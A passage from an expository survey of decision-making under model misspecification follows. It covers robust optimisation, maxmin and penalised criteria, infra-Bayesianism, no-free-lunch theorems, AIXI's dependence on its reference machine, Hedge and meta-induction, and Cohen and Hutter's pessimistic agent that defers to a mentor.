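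A common way to train such a model is to alternate between giving more weight to the groups with the highest loss and adjusting the model to reduce the weighted loss. Kuhn and colleagues class the group method as a special case of a restricted divergence ball, in which the groups correspond to the recorded situations. The method therefore has the same limitation, since it can change the proportions of hospitals A and B but cannot add hospital C. If C uses a different scanner, the 6% limit doesn't apply there.

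The method also has some of maximin's weaknesses. If hospital B's images are so blurred that no classifier can get below 30% error, training will reduce the error at B slightly even if that greatly increases the error at A. Minimax regret would avoid this by comparing each group's error with the lowest error achievable for that group, but someone has to estimate those lowest errors.

Even if nobody has labelled the groups, a divergence ball can cover every group above a certain size. A group that makes up a share α of the data has a Kullback-Leibler divergence of ln(1/α) from the whole, so a ball of radius ln 10 (about 2.3) contains every group that makes up at least a tenth of the data. It also contains every other subset of that size, including the tenth on which the model does worst. If many of those examples are mislabelled, much of the training will go towards fitting the wrong labels.

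## Can a decision maker allow for the truth lying outside all its models?

An ambiguity set protects the town only if the true distribution lies inside it. The guarantee that a Bayesian's predictions will eventually match the truth has a similar condition, called realizability, which requires the truth to be among the models she considers. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, notes that any starting probability above zero for the true model is enough. If none of her models is true, they are misspecified and the guarantee no longer holds.

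### Settling on the closest wrong model

Suppose someone flips a fair coin but considers only two models, one in which it lands heads 30% of the time and another in which it does so 80% of the time. She starts by thinking them equally likely, and then sees 50 heads in 100 flips. The 30% model is now about 800,000 times as probable as the other, so she is almost certain of a model that is badly wrong.

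Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions a Bayesian's beliefs end up confined to a particular set of the wrong models. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, restate the result for a finite list. The surviving models θ are those with the highest value of

$$\sum_x p^*(x)\,\ln p_\theta(x)$$

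where p\*(x) is the true probability of observation x and p_θ(x) is its probability under the model. These are the models with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. In the coin example the values are −0.78 for the 30% model and −0.92 for the 80% model. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a similar result for models that no finite number of parameters can describe.

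Berk also found that beliefs may never settle. Suppose the two models put the chance of heads at 40% and 60%, which are equally far from the truth. Each head multiplies the odds on the 60% model by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 1,000 flips, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 30, which makes the odds roughly 200,000 to 1 in favour of one model. As the flips continue, she will swing between near certainty in one model and in the other. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-making Under Model Misspecification*, found both failures, settling on a wrong model and endlessly mixing the models, in a common learning method that uses its current beliefs to choose each action.

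Gelb gives a case in which no amount of data helps. The learner assumes that a coin has a fixed bias and initially considers every bias equally likely. After h heads in n flips, it gives the next head a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). The actual sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, each run twice as long as the last. At the end of every run of heads, the learner gives heads a probability of 2/3, but a longer run of tails follows. If heads and tails simply alternated, the same learner would approach 1/2, which misses the pattern but gets the overall frequency right. Misspecification can therefore do a little harm or a great deal, and the learner can't tell which from its confidence.

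An ordinary statistical check can reveal some of these errors. If a coin lands heads 30% of the time, fewer than one in 10,000 runs of 100 flips will contain 50 or more heads, so the first observer has good reason to reject both of her models. But the check doesn't supply a better model, and she may have to act before she finds one.

Bervoets and colleagues suggest learning more slowly. Their learner moves only part of the way from its old belief to the Bayesian one, and the steps shrink as data accumulate. They prove that its predictions approach those of the best mixture of the models on the list. With the 40% and 60% models, an equal mixture predicts a fair coin exactly, whereas a Bayesian learner never stops swinging between the two models. This improves on Bayesian learning when the truth is a mixture of the models, but if the coin lands heads 90% of the time, the best mixture still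 predicts 60%.

### Keeping a set of probabilities

A planner who doesn't trust any one probability distribution can use several. The usual motivation for this is a choice Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. A second holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of the two colours. You choose an urn and win $100 if the ball drawn from it is a named colour. Many people prefer the first urn whichever colour is named, and no single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain this. Their preference would imply that red and black each have a probability below one half in the second urn, but the two probabilities must add up to 1.

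In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed that such choices can follow a consistent rule, known as maxmin expected utility. If a person's preferences obey their axioms, she chooses as though she had a set C of distributions and valued each plan at

$$V(f) = \min_{p \in C} \sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s))$$

If C contains every share of red from 40% to 60%, a bet on either colour is worth $40 in the second urn and $50 in the first. One of the axioms, much like Milnor's coin-toss condition, concerns hedging. Someone who stakes half on each colour in the second urn is certain to get $50, so the mixture can be better than either bet alone.

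Distributionally robust optimisation uses the same formula, but a statistician builds its set of distributions around recorded data. Gilboa and Schmeidler derive C from the person's preferences, as Savage derived a single distribution. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues point out in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2025) that C then has no formal connection to evidence about probabilities. The truth may therefore lie outside C. Every distribution in C also covers the same list of situations. If the second urn also contains green balls that nobody has thought of, a bet on red can be worth less than $40.

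### A price for leaving the model

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted an approach from control theory. They start from a single reference model q and allow for other distributions at a price:

$$V_\lambda(f) = \min_p \Big\{ \sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s)) + \lambda \sum_s p(s) \ln\frac{p(s)}{q(s)} \Big\}$$

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. A divergence ball counts every distribution inside it fully and ignores the rest, whereas here a distribution counts for less the further it is from q. The parameter λ is the price of each unit of divergence. If λ is infinite, the planner trusts the model completely and maximises expected payoff. As λ falls she fears misspecification more, and near zero the rule becomes maximin over the situations that q allows. The minimum has a simple form:

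$$V_\lambda(f) = -\lambda \ln \sum_s q(s)\, e^{-u(f(s))/\lambda}$$

Suppose the council's reference model gives a normal year 70%, a dry year 20% and a severe drought 10%. The values of the three plans are:

| Plan | λ infinite | λ = 20 | λ = 5 | λ near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir | 88 | 61.9 | 31.5 | 20 |
| Desalination | 59.1 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 55 |
| Mixed | 71.8 | 67.0 | 51.4 | 40 |

The rule selects the reservoir if λ is above about 25, the mixed plan if λ is between about 9 and 25, and desalination if λ is below about 9. Any of the three plans can therefore be justified by the choice of λ, a number most councillors would find hard to interpret.

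One way to interpret λ is to look at the distribution that attains the minimum. When λ is 20, the worst distribution for the reservoir raises the probability of severe drought from 10% to 81%. The worst distribution for desalination raises it only to 12%, because a drought hardly affects that plan. Hansen and Sargent suggest asking how easily the available data could distinguish the worst distribution from the reference model. If the probability of severe drought were 81% a year, the chance of five years in a row without one would be about 1 in 4,500. A town that has recently had five such years should therefore choose a higher λ, provided it thinks those years are still a guide to the climate.

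The penalty replaces the boundary of an ambiguity set, but the planner still works from a list of situations. As with a Kullback-Leibler ball, the planner never considers a long power failure if q gives it zero probability.

### Doubt among models and doubt about all of them

A council with several climate models may not know which is right, and may also suspect that none of them is. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues separate these two doubts. They call the models with a scientific motivation structured models, and write Q for the set of them. Unstructured models are all the other distributions, which serve only to explore how the structured ones could be wrong. A plan's value is

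$$V(f) = \min_p \Big\{ \sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s)) + \min_{q \in Q} c(p,q) \Big\}$$

where c(p,q) is the penalty for the distance between p and q. A distribution close to any one of the structured models is cheap to consider. With Hansen and Sargent's penalty, as an earlier version of the paper shows, the council can calculate V_λ under each structured model and take the lowest value.

Suppose the council adds a second model for a drier climate, with 40% normal years, 30% dry years and 30% severe droughts. Its choice then depends on both doubts:

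| Models considered | No fear that all are wrong | λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| First model only | Reservoir (88) | Mixed (67.0) |
| Both models | Reservoir (70) | Desalination (57.8) |

Without the penalty, the criterion is maxmin expected utility over the two models. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues regard someone who uses this criterion as neutral about misspecification. She acts as if one of her models were right, even if she knows that both are wrong.

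The bottom right cell looks odd because both models give the reservoir the highest expected payoff and desalination the lowest. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues prove that, within their family of criteria, only maxmin always ranks options as the models do when the models agree. But models built on the same assumptions may share the same error, so a council that fears misspecification can treat their agreement as weaker evidence than it seems. For simple bets on whether an event will happen, the version with Hansen and Sargent's penalty follows the models whenever they agree on which event is more likely.

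The council must also use some judgment in setting the penalty when it consults more experts. With a fixed λ, adding a model can never raise a plan's value. But a wider range of models might reasonably make the council less afraid that it has missed the truth, which would justify a higher λ. The earlier version acknowledges this and leaves a more general treatment for later work.

However much the council fears misspecification, it still ignores any event that all its structured models rule out. One of the axioms requires it to be indifferent between two plans if every structured model gives a probability of exactly 1 to their having identical results. Yet the criterion can be extremely sensitive to a disaster that one model barely allows. Suppose an accident at the desalination plant would have a payoff of −200. If both models rule it out, desalination is worth 57.8. If the drier model gives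 it a probability of 0.1%, the value falls to about −62, although the expected payoff under that model falls by only 0.3.

### Hypotheses about part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism allows a hypothesis to describe only part of the world. Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor, and Vanessa Kosoy presented it in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), as part of research on the theory of artificial agents. One of their examples is the hypothesis that every other digit in a sequence is 0, which leaves the remaining digits open. The hypothesis is represented by the set of all probability distributions in which those digits are 0. An agent values a policy at its worst expected payoff over the set, as in maxmin expected utility. The hope is that a world too complex to model completely will still have some simple properties that an agent can learn and use.

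Gelb illustrates the advantage with a bet. Omega, who is very good at predicting people, has two yes-or-no questions, and each answer is equally likely to be yes. Omega picks one question to ask, and a correct answer wins $1.10 while a wrong one loses $1. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that Omega's choice is independent of his own answers, so he expects to gain 5 cents. But he would get both questions right only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega can ask one that he will get wrong, so he loses an average of 47.5 cents. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, makes no assumption about how Omega chooses. In the worst case she considers, betting loses money on average, so she declines, much as Kay recommends when strangers offer odds. Bob could also have declined if he had included a scheming Omega among his models, but Ingrid could decline without describing the scheme.

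When an agent uses worst-case reasoning, a plan that looked best beforehand may stop looking best halfway through, once the agent has learned something. In Appel and Kosoy's example, an agent sees how a fair coin lands and then says "heads" or "tails". It is in one of two environments and has no probabilities for them. In the first, it earns 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise. In the second, if the coin lands tails, it earns 0.5 whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

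Saying "tails" when the coin lands tails is clearly sensible. The remaining question is what to say when it lands heads:

| What to say if the coin lands heads | First environment | Second environment | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the flip: "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Before the flip: "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| After seeing heads, ordinary update: "heads" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After seeing heads, ordinary update: "tails" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

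Before the flip, the best plan is to say "tails". After an ordinary update the two answers tie, so the agent has lost its reason to follow the plan. Appel and Kosoy repair this by keeping a record of the value in the branch that did not happen. Each environment becomes a pair (m, b), where m gives the weights of the possible histories and b is a fixed sum. When the agent observes an event L, the pair changes to

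$$(m,\; b) \;\longmapsto\; \big(m \text{ restricted to } L,\;\; b + \text{the payoff } m \text{ assigns outside } L\big)$$

A final rescaling doesn't affect the choice. In the example, the tails branch was worth 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. Adding these values to half the payoffs in the last two rows gives the figures in the first two rows again, so the agent still says "tails". To stay consistent, the agent has to let its choice depend on what it would have earned if the coin had landed the other way, which some people will find strange. An agent that ignores the other branch can end up abandoning its own best plan.

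Infra-Bayesian hypotheses still cover a fixed space of outcomes, which contains every possible sequence of actions and observations. Listing these sequences is less demanding than listing possible causes. A town that describes the world by gauge readings and laboratory tests can list every possible result without having thought of a chemical spill, which would appear as an unusual sequence. However, someone still has to assign a payoff to every sequence, including those whose meaning nobody understands yet.

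### The first infra-Bayesian learning agent

In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) studied how well such an agent can learn when it chooses repeatedly among options that each have a set of distributions instead of a single one. In one special case, her method's total regret after N rounds grows roughly in proportion to √N, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. She left open when a computer can run such methods efficiently and how to extend the results to settings where actions change the agent's situation.

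The first implementation came two years later, in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026). The agent chooses repeatedly between two arms, each of which gives a reward of 1 or nothing. The first arm's chance of giving a reward can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, and the second's anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8. A process that the agent doesn't understand, and that may be working against it, resets these chances every round. In the worst case they are 0.3 and 0.4, so the agent always pulls the second arm and can count on an average reward of at least 0.4.

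Aryal and colleagues compared the infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesian agents that were each certain of one corner of the permitted range. For example, an agent certain that the chances are 0.7 and 0.4 always pulls the first arm. Its largest regret is 0.5 per round, when the chances are really 0.3 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent's largest regret is 0.3 per round, when the chances are 0.7 and 0.4. Over 100 rounds, the totals are 50 and 30. Neither agent learns, so their regret per round doesn't shrink.

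This is a weak test of the theory. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the permitted range would also pull the second arm. The second arm's range is the first arm's range shifted up by 0.1, so most sensible rules would choose the second arm. The advantage in regret also depends on the ranges. If the first arm's range were 0.3 to 0.95 and the second's 0.4 to 0.5, the infra-Bayesian agent would still pull the second arm, but its largest regret would be 0.55 per round, compared with 0.2 for always pulling the first.

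The other bandit experiment is more informative. One arm gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent must learn which is which. In a risky world, the better arm also occasionally takes away 1,000 points. The Bayesian agents start by assigning a probability to being in a risky world, while the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign one.

| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
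|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the disaster that the badly misinformed Bayesian suffers, but in safe worlds it gives up nearly all the benefit of the better arm. The regret figures imply that pulling the better arm loses 9.6 points per round on average in a risky world and gains 0.4 in a safe one. A Bayesian agent that knew which arm was better would avoid it if the probability of a risky world were above 4%. So an ordinary prior with a modest allowance for risk would have made a Bayesian agent about as cautious. Both kinds of agent also included the risky world among their hypotheses from the start.

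The implementation handles only stateless problems, in which an action never changes the options available later. Even after losing 1,000 points, the agent has the same two arms in the next round, whereas a town that poisons its reservoir can't go back to the options it had before. Aryal and colleagues leave decisions with several steps and larger sets of hypotheses to future work.

### When the set is too wide

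The standard objection to all these proposals is that a set wide enough to include the truth may be too wide to help choose between plans. If the council allows every distribution over its table, which has a column for an earthquake that destroys whatever it has built, every plan is worth 0.

Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues can reply that the penalty makes remote distributions count for less, although the council must then decide how much less. Infra-Bayesians reply that the agent assumes the worst only within each hypothesis. It can spread ordinary probabilities over many partial hypotheses and learn from experience which to rely on. One hypothesis might cap the chance of an earthquake, and a long record without earthquakes would support it.

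Partial knowledge can be enough for a decision. Suppose the council believes only that severe drought has a probability of at most 20%, and has no view about how the remaining probability divides between normal and dry years. The worst expected payoffs are 68 for the reservoir, 57.4 for desalination and 60.8 for the mixed plan, so the council builds the reservoir.

It can even include a column for "something else". If that column has a probability of at most 3.7% and no payoff can fall below 0, the worst expected payoffs become 65.0, 55.3 and 58.4. The food inspector couldn't use a catch-all without a probability for the evidence under an unknown explanation, whereas the council needs only a limit on the probability and a limit on the loss. But because the council knows nothing about the unlisted year, it must assume the same payoff of 0 for every plan. The new column therefore lowers all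 three values by similar amounts and barely changes how they compare.

To prepare for a surprise, the council would need some belief about how surprises affect the plans differently, for example that a desalination plant can break down in more ways than a dam. Sceptics of infra-Bayesianism suspect that useful hypotheses will need so many such details that they become almost as hard to write down as complete models.

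## Can one procedure do well in every possible environment?

If a procedure learned well in any environment, a planner would not have to describe the world, even partially. In the 1990s David Wolpert published the no-free-lunch theorems, which many readers took to rule out such a procedure. Wolpert (2020) summarises them in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* as showing that, if every possible problem is equally likely, all learning algorithms perform equally well on cases they have not already seen.

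Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the idea with a daily bowl of oatmeal, which is either tasty (T) or not (N). Each morning someone predicts which it will be, based on the earlier days. Three days have eight possible histories. The table shows the number of wrong predictions made by two rules that both guess T on the first day. After that, one predicts that each day will be like the day before, and the other predicts that it will differ.

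| Rule | TTT | TTN | TNT | TNN | NTT | NTN | NNT | NNN | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as yesterday | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Opposite of yesterday | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 12 |

Both rules get 12 of their 24 predictions wrong. Each of the 128 possible rules of this kind makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in three histories, and an error every day in one history. Whatever has happened so far, half of the histories that are still possible continue with T and half with N, so any prediction is wrong in half of them.

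The theorems also apply to respected methods such as cross-validation, which chooses the candidate that performs best on held-out data. Wolpert compares it with anti-cross-validation, which chooses the candidate that performs worst. The two methods do equally well on average over all possible problems, when each win is weighted by its size.

### What the uniform average assumes

Treating the eight histories as equally likely means assuming that each morning is an independent toss of a fair coin, so a record of past mornings can't help anyone predict the next one. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that after 1,000 years of blue skies, a uniform average makes a green sky tomorrow just as likely as a blue one. The assumption is also a strong one for an endless sequence of breakfasts, because it implies near certainty that half of them will be tasty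 in the long run and that no computer program could generate the sequence.

Wolpert replies that he uses a uniform distribution only as a tool and does not advocate it. He argues that anyone who thinks one method better than another must be assuming a distribution that favours it. He also proves the same result for an average over distributions instead of problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this only raises the same question one level up, and that Wolpert must justify his average just as his critics must justify theirs.

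Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a weaker claim that doesn't rely on an average. For any rule that goes from data alone to a conclusion, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other rule does well. For example, "same as yesterday" is wrong every day in the history NTN, but a rule that starts with N and then predicts the opposite of yesterday is right every day. However, they add that many standard methods also take a model of the problem, which the user supplies. Learning theory can be used to show that such a method does about as well as possible relative to whichever model it receives, and in this sense cross-validation is better than its opposite.

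### Weighting environments by simplicity

Instead of treating all environments alike, one can give more weight to simple ones. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter did this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for the intelligence of a policy π is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

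E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the policy's expected total reward in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a 20-bit description counts about a thousandth as much as one with a 10-bit description. The weights cannot all be equal because E is infinite.

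AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer could run, maximises expected reward under weights of this kind, so it gets the highest possible score if the measure uses the same weights. The set E includes worlds in which chemicals spill into reservoirs, even if no one has thought of that possibility, so it covers far more possibilities than any table a planner could write.

The case for the weights is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits those four numbers equally well but gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter think we reject it because it is more complicated.

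Legg and Hutter accept that a simplicity rule will sometimes fail badly. In one of their examples, a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each in turn. The player gets the note for saying yes and loses it for saying no. A sensible player soon says yes every time, but the stranger has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says yes in the thirteenth round. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still regard yes as the intelligent answer, and they want a measure that rewards such reasoning on average. An average may not satisfy someone who wants an agent to survive surprises.

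Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, object to Occam's razor itself. They know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real, and they think people disagree greatly about what counts as simple. They would rather scientists report what follows from each plausible hypothesis that fits the evidence than pick the simplest.

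### When the optimal agent behaves badly

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In the theory, choosing a language means choosing a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Changing the machine changes K by at most the length of a program that translates between the two. The choice matters little for prediction, where a change of machine adds at most a fixed number of errors. But Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that it can matter a great deal for an agent that acts.

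Leike and Hutter's main construction works for any routine that a computer could carry out. Suppose the routine is to keep a valve shut, which earns 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, while opening the valve would earn 1. They choose a machine that gives a very short program to one particular environment. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent sticks to the routine, but gives no further reward after the first departure. If the agent starts out about 95% confident that it is in this environment, it expects at most about 0.05 from opening the valve, so it keeps the valve shut.

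Experience never corrects the mistake because, as long as the agent obeys, the peculiar environment predicts exactly the same observations as the agent's other hypotheses do on average. The agent would have to disobey to find out whether the threat is real, and it considers that too dangerous.

With a suitable machine, AIXI can therefore end up following almost any routine. For example, it could predict only every third digit of a sequence correctly, when random guessing would get half of them right. If one machine determines the agent's weights and another determines its score, the score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. There is also a machine on which doing nothing rates as almost the most intelligent policy.

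Ruling out peculiar machines would require a satisfactory definition of a natural one, which nobody has found. Requiring a short translation to and from some standard machine leaves open which machine should be the standard. Hutter had also proved that no policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter showed that the same is true of every policy, so it is no reason to prefer AIXI. For any policy, there is an environment that rewards exactly what it does and punishes everything else.

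According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), adding exploration can reduce the problem. In Thompson sampling, for example, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if it were true. Such an agent would probably open the valve eventually, which is a good idea only if the threat is empty.

### Guarantees against a list of rivals

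Another approach drops the weights on environments and proves a guarantee that holds for every possible sequence of events. The guarantee is only relative to a list of other strategies, all of which may do badly. Suppose a waterworks receives daily forecasts from N strategies. Each day every strategy has a loss between 0 and 1, and the waterworks sees all the losses afterwards. Its regret after T days is its own total loss minus the lowest total loss of any single strategy. This regret builds up over time, unlike minimax regret, which concerned a single decision.

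Sterkenburg's *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* explains how the obvious method, following whichever strategy has done best so far, can fail. Suppose there are two strategies, "always wet" and "always dry", and the weather is always the opposite of what the waterworks predicts. After 1,000 days the waterworks has been wrong 1,000 times, while the better strategy has been wrong at most 500 times. Any method that commits to a definite forecast each day can fail in this way.

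The Hedge algorithm avoids this by spreading its bets. It gives every strategy the same weight at first, and the weights then depend on the strategies' total losses so far, written Lᵢ:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{-\eta L_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\eta L_j}}$$

The waterworks can average the forecasts using these weights or use them as probabilities for choosing one strategy at random. The learning rate η controls how fast the weights respond to losses. *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) gives the bound that Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire proved for Hedge. If η is √(8 ln N / T), then

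$$\text{regret} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{T}{2}\ln N}$$

The proof follows the sum of the terms e^{−ηLᵢ}, which starts at N. If Hedge's own loss in a round is h, a standard inequality shows that the round multiplies this sum by at most e^{−ηh + η²/8}. Let H be Hedge's total loss after T rounds and L\* the best strategy's. The sum is then at most N e^{−ηH + η²T/8}. It is also at least e^{−ηL\*}, because that is one of its terms. Taking logarithms gives

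$$H - L^* \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}$$

The recommended η makes the two terms on the right equal, and their sum is the bound.

With 10 strategies and 1,000 rounds, the bound is about 34 units of extra loss, or 3.4% per round. The learning rate is about 0.14, so a strategy that has lost 20 units more than the leader has about a fifteenth of the leader's weight. Over a million rounds, the bound falls to about 0.1% per round. Increasing the number of strategies from 10 to 1,000 raises the 1,000-round bound only to 59 units. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) reports that no algorithm can improve on this rate of growth in the worst case, although more aggressive methods can do better on easy sequences.

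If the waterworks chooses strategies at random, the bound applies to its average loss over those random choices, and it holds only if the weather does not depend on which choice was made.

### An answer to Hume

Induction is the practice of projecting past patterns into the future. The philosopher David Hume argued that we can't justify it by its past success, because expecting that success to continue already relies on induction. A believer in counter-induction, who always expects patterns to break, could argue just as well that her method has always failed and will therefore succeed next time.

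Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, defends an answer that uses results like the one for Hedge. He first applies induction to methods instead of events. A meta-inductivist looks at the track records of all the prediction methods available to her and averages their predictions, with weights like Hedge's. Mathematics alone guarantees that in the long run she will do at least as well as the best of them, even in a world with genuine clairvoyants. With m methods and n rounds, her average shortfall is at most

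$$1.77\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{n}}$$

For ten methods, the bound is 8.5 percentage points after 1,000 rounds and about 0.3 after a million. It is looser than Hedge's bound, but it doesn't require knowing the number of rounds in advance.

The second step is empirical. Ordinary inductive methods, including those of science, have so far predicted better than horoscopes or guesswork, so the meta-inductivist has reason to favour them. Schurz argues that this is not circular, because the mathematics already justified trusting track records.

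Sterkenburg thinks the argument achieves a lot but justifies following science only for now, because the weights could shift as new results come in. Schurz accepts this and compares it to how evidence supports a scientific theory that later evidence may overturn. He extends the method to predictions about the distant future, but concedes that laws meant to hold forever need a justification beyond predictive success.

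### What the list leaves out

Schurz acknowledges that his guarantee concerns optimality, not reliability, since the best available method may still perform badly. If all ten of the waterworks' strategies are wrong on 60% of days, Hedge's bound allows it to be wrong on up to 63.4%, while tossing a coin would be wrong on 50%. Hedge can be used without listing the possible situations, but it relies on a given set of strategies and will do badly in any unforeseen situation where they all do badly.

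Doing nearly as well as a good rival may be of little use if conditions change. Suppose one forecaster is right on the first 900 days and wrong on the last 100, after the climate shifts, while a second is wrong until the shift and right afterwards. The first is better over the whole period, with 100 errors. Hedge is expected to make about 109 errors, well within the bound of 119. But Hedge is almost certain to be wrong on each of the last 100 days, because the second forecaster would need 900 days to catch up with the first.

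The waterworks would do better if it added every strategy that switches once from one forecaster to the other, bringing the total to 2,000. One of these strategies makes no errors, so Hedge would then make at most about 62 errors on average. Schurz also describes versions in which new methods join the list later. In either case, someone still has to devise a forecaster that predicts well in the new climate.

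*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction as using a list of experts that includes every computable environment, so one of them always does well. The method gives simpler experts higher starting weights. Hedge can do the same, and the logarithm of 1 divided by the expert's starting weight then replaces ln N in its bound. For an expert with a 1,000-bit program, that logarithm is about 693. Even with the best learning rate for that expert, the bound then allows 589 units of extra loss over 1,000 rounds, so it guarantees little.

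### Two doors

All these guarantees assume that a bad choice in one round doesn't affect later rounds. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors, with no information about which is which. Behind one door it loses nothing in any round, while behind the other it loses 1 in every round and can never leave.

Whatever procedure the agent uses, it picks one of the two doors with probability at least one half. If that door is the bad one, the expected loss over 1,000 rounds is at least 500, while choosing the other door loses nothing. Hedge's regret bound for two strategies is only 19. The bound still holds, but it applies to regret measured on the events that actually occurred. Once the agent is behind the bad door, "choose left" and "choose right" both lose 1 in every remaining round, so the measured regret is at most 1, even though choosing the other door would have avoided a loss of 1,000.

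The bad door is a trap, a situation in which no later action can recover the lost value. In the game with the $10 notes, the thirteenth round is also a trap. Leike and Hutter use two doors to show that for any version of AIXI, there is a machine under which AIXI's first action leads to the bad door. AIXI then scores close to 0, while an agent that starts differently scores close to 1.

Theorists can rule out traps by assuming that an agent can always return to any situation it has left. Leike and Hutter note that, under this assumption, a Bayesian agent that looks further and further ahead eventually acts optimally. The assumption fails when an action can't be undone, such as when a town poisons its reservoir.

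Theorists could also use a weaker standard, which requires only that the average gap between the agent's performance and the best it could do from its current position shrink to zero. But an agent behind the bad door meets this standard perfectly, because nothing it does there makes any difference. Leike and Hutter add that meeting the standard in every computable environment requires too much exploration, including actions the agent itself expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

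### Asking for help and expecting the worst

If an agent can't safely find out where the traps are by trial and error, it could learn from someone who knows. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent that has a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step the agent does the following:

1. It ranks its models of the world by their current probabilities and keeps the most probable ones until together they exceed a share β, say 95%.
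2. It finds the plan with the best worst-case value over those models.
3. It estimates what the mentor could achieve, by drawing a model of the world and a model of the mentor at random from its beliefs.
4. If the mentor's estimated value is higher by more than a random margin, or if its own best worst-case value is zero, it lets the mentor choose the action.

Suppose four models have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 12% and 3%, and only the fourth predicts that opening a valve would be disastrous. If β is 95%, the agent ignores the fourth model because the first three already cover 97%. If β is 98%, the agent includes the fourth model and does not open the valve.

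Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that the probability of its asking for help falls to zero. It can also improve on the mentor. If the mentor chooses at random between an action that pays 1 and another that pays 0.5, the agent comes to prefer the first. Their main safety result concerns unprecedented events. For any event E in a broad class, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

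$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

Here w(μ) is the agent's initial probability for the true world. The other factor, c_E, compares that probability with the probability of a copy of the true world in which all rewards stop once E happens. The copy makes the same predictions as the true world until E happens, so experience cannot rule it out until then, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent always takes it into account. The same kind of untestable threat kept AIXI's valve shut, but here it makes the agent safer, even if nobody has described E to the agent or thought of it.

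The required pessimism can be extreme. If w(μ) is 1% and c_E is 0.1%, a 95% guarantee requires β to be 99.99995%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, which could make w(μ) much larger in practice.

The proofs assume that the true world is among the agent's models, that the mentor's policy is among its models of the mentor, and that actual rewards never fall below some positive amount. No computer could carry out the calculations in the general case. The guarantee covers only events that the agent would cause. If a new situation arises in which every available action looks potentially disastrous, the agent turns to its mentor, who may not understand the situation any better.

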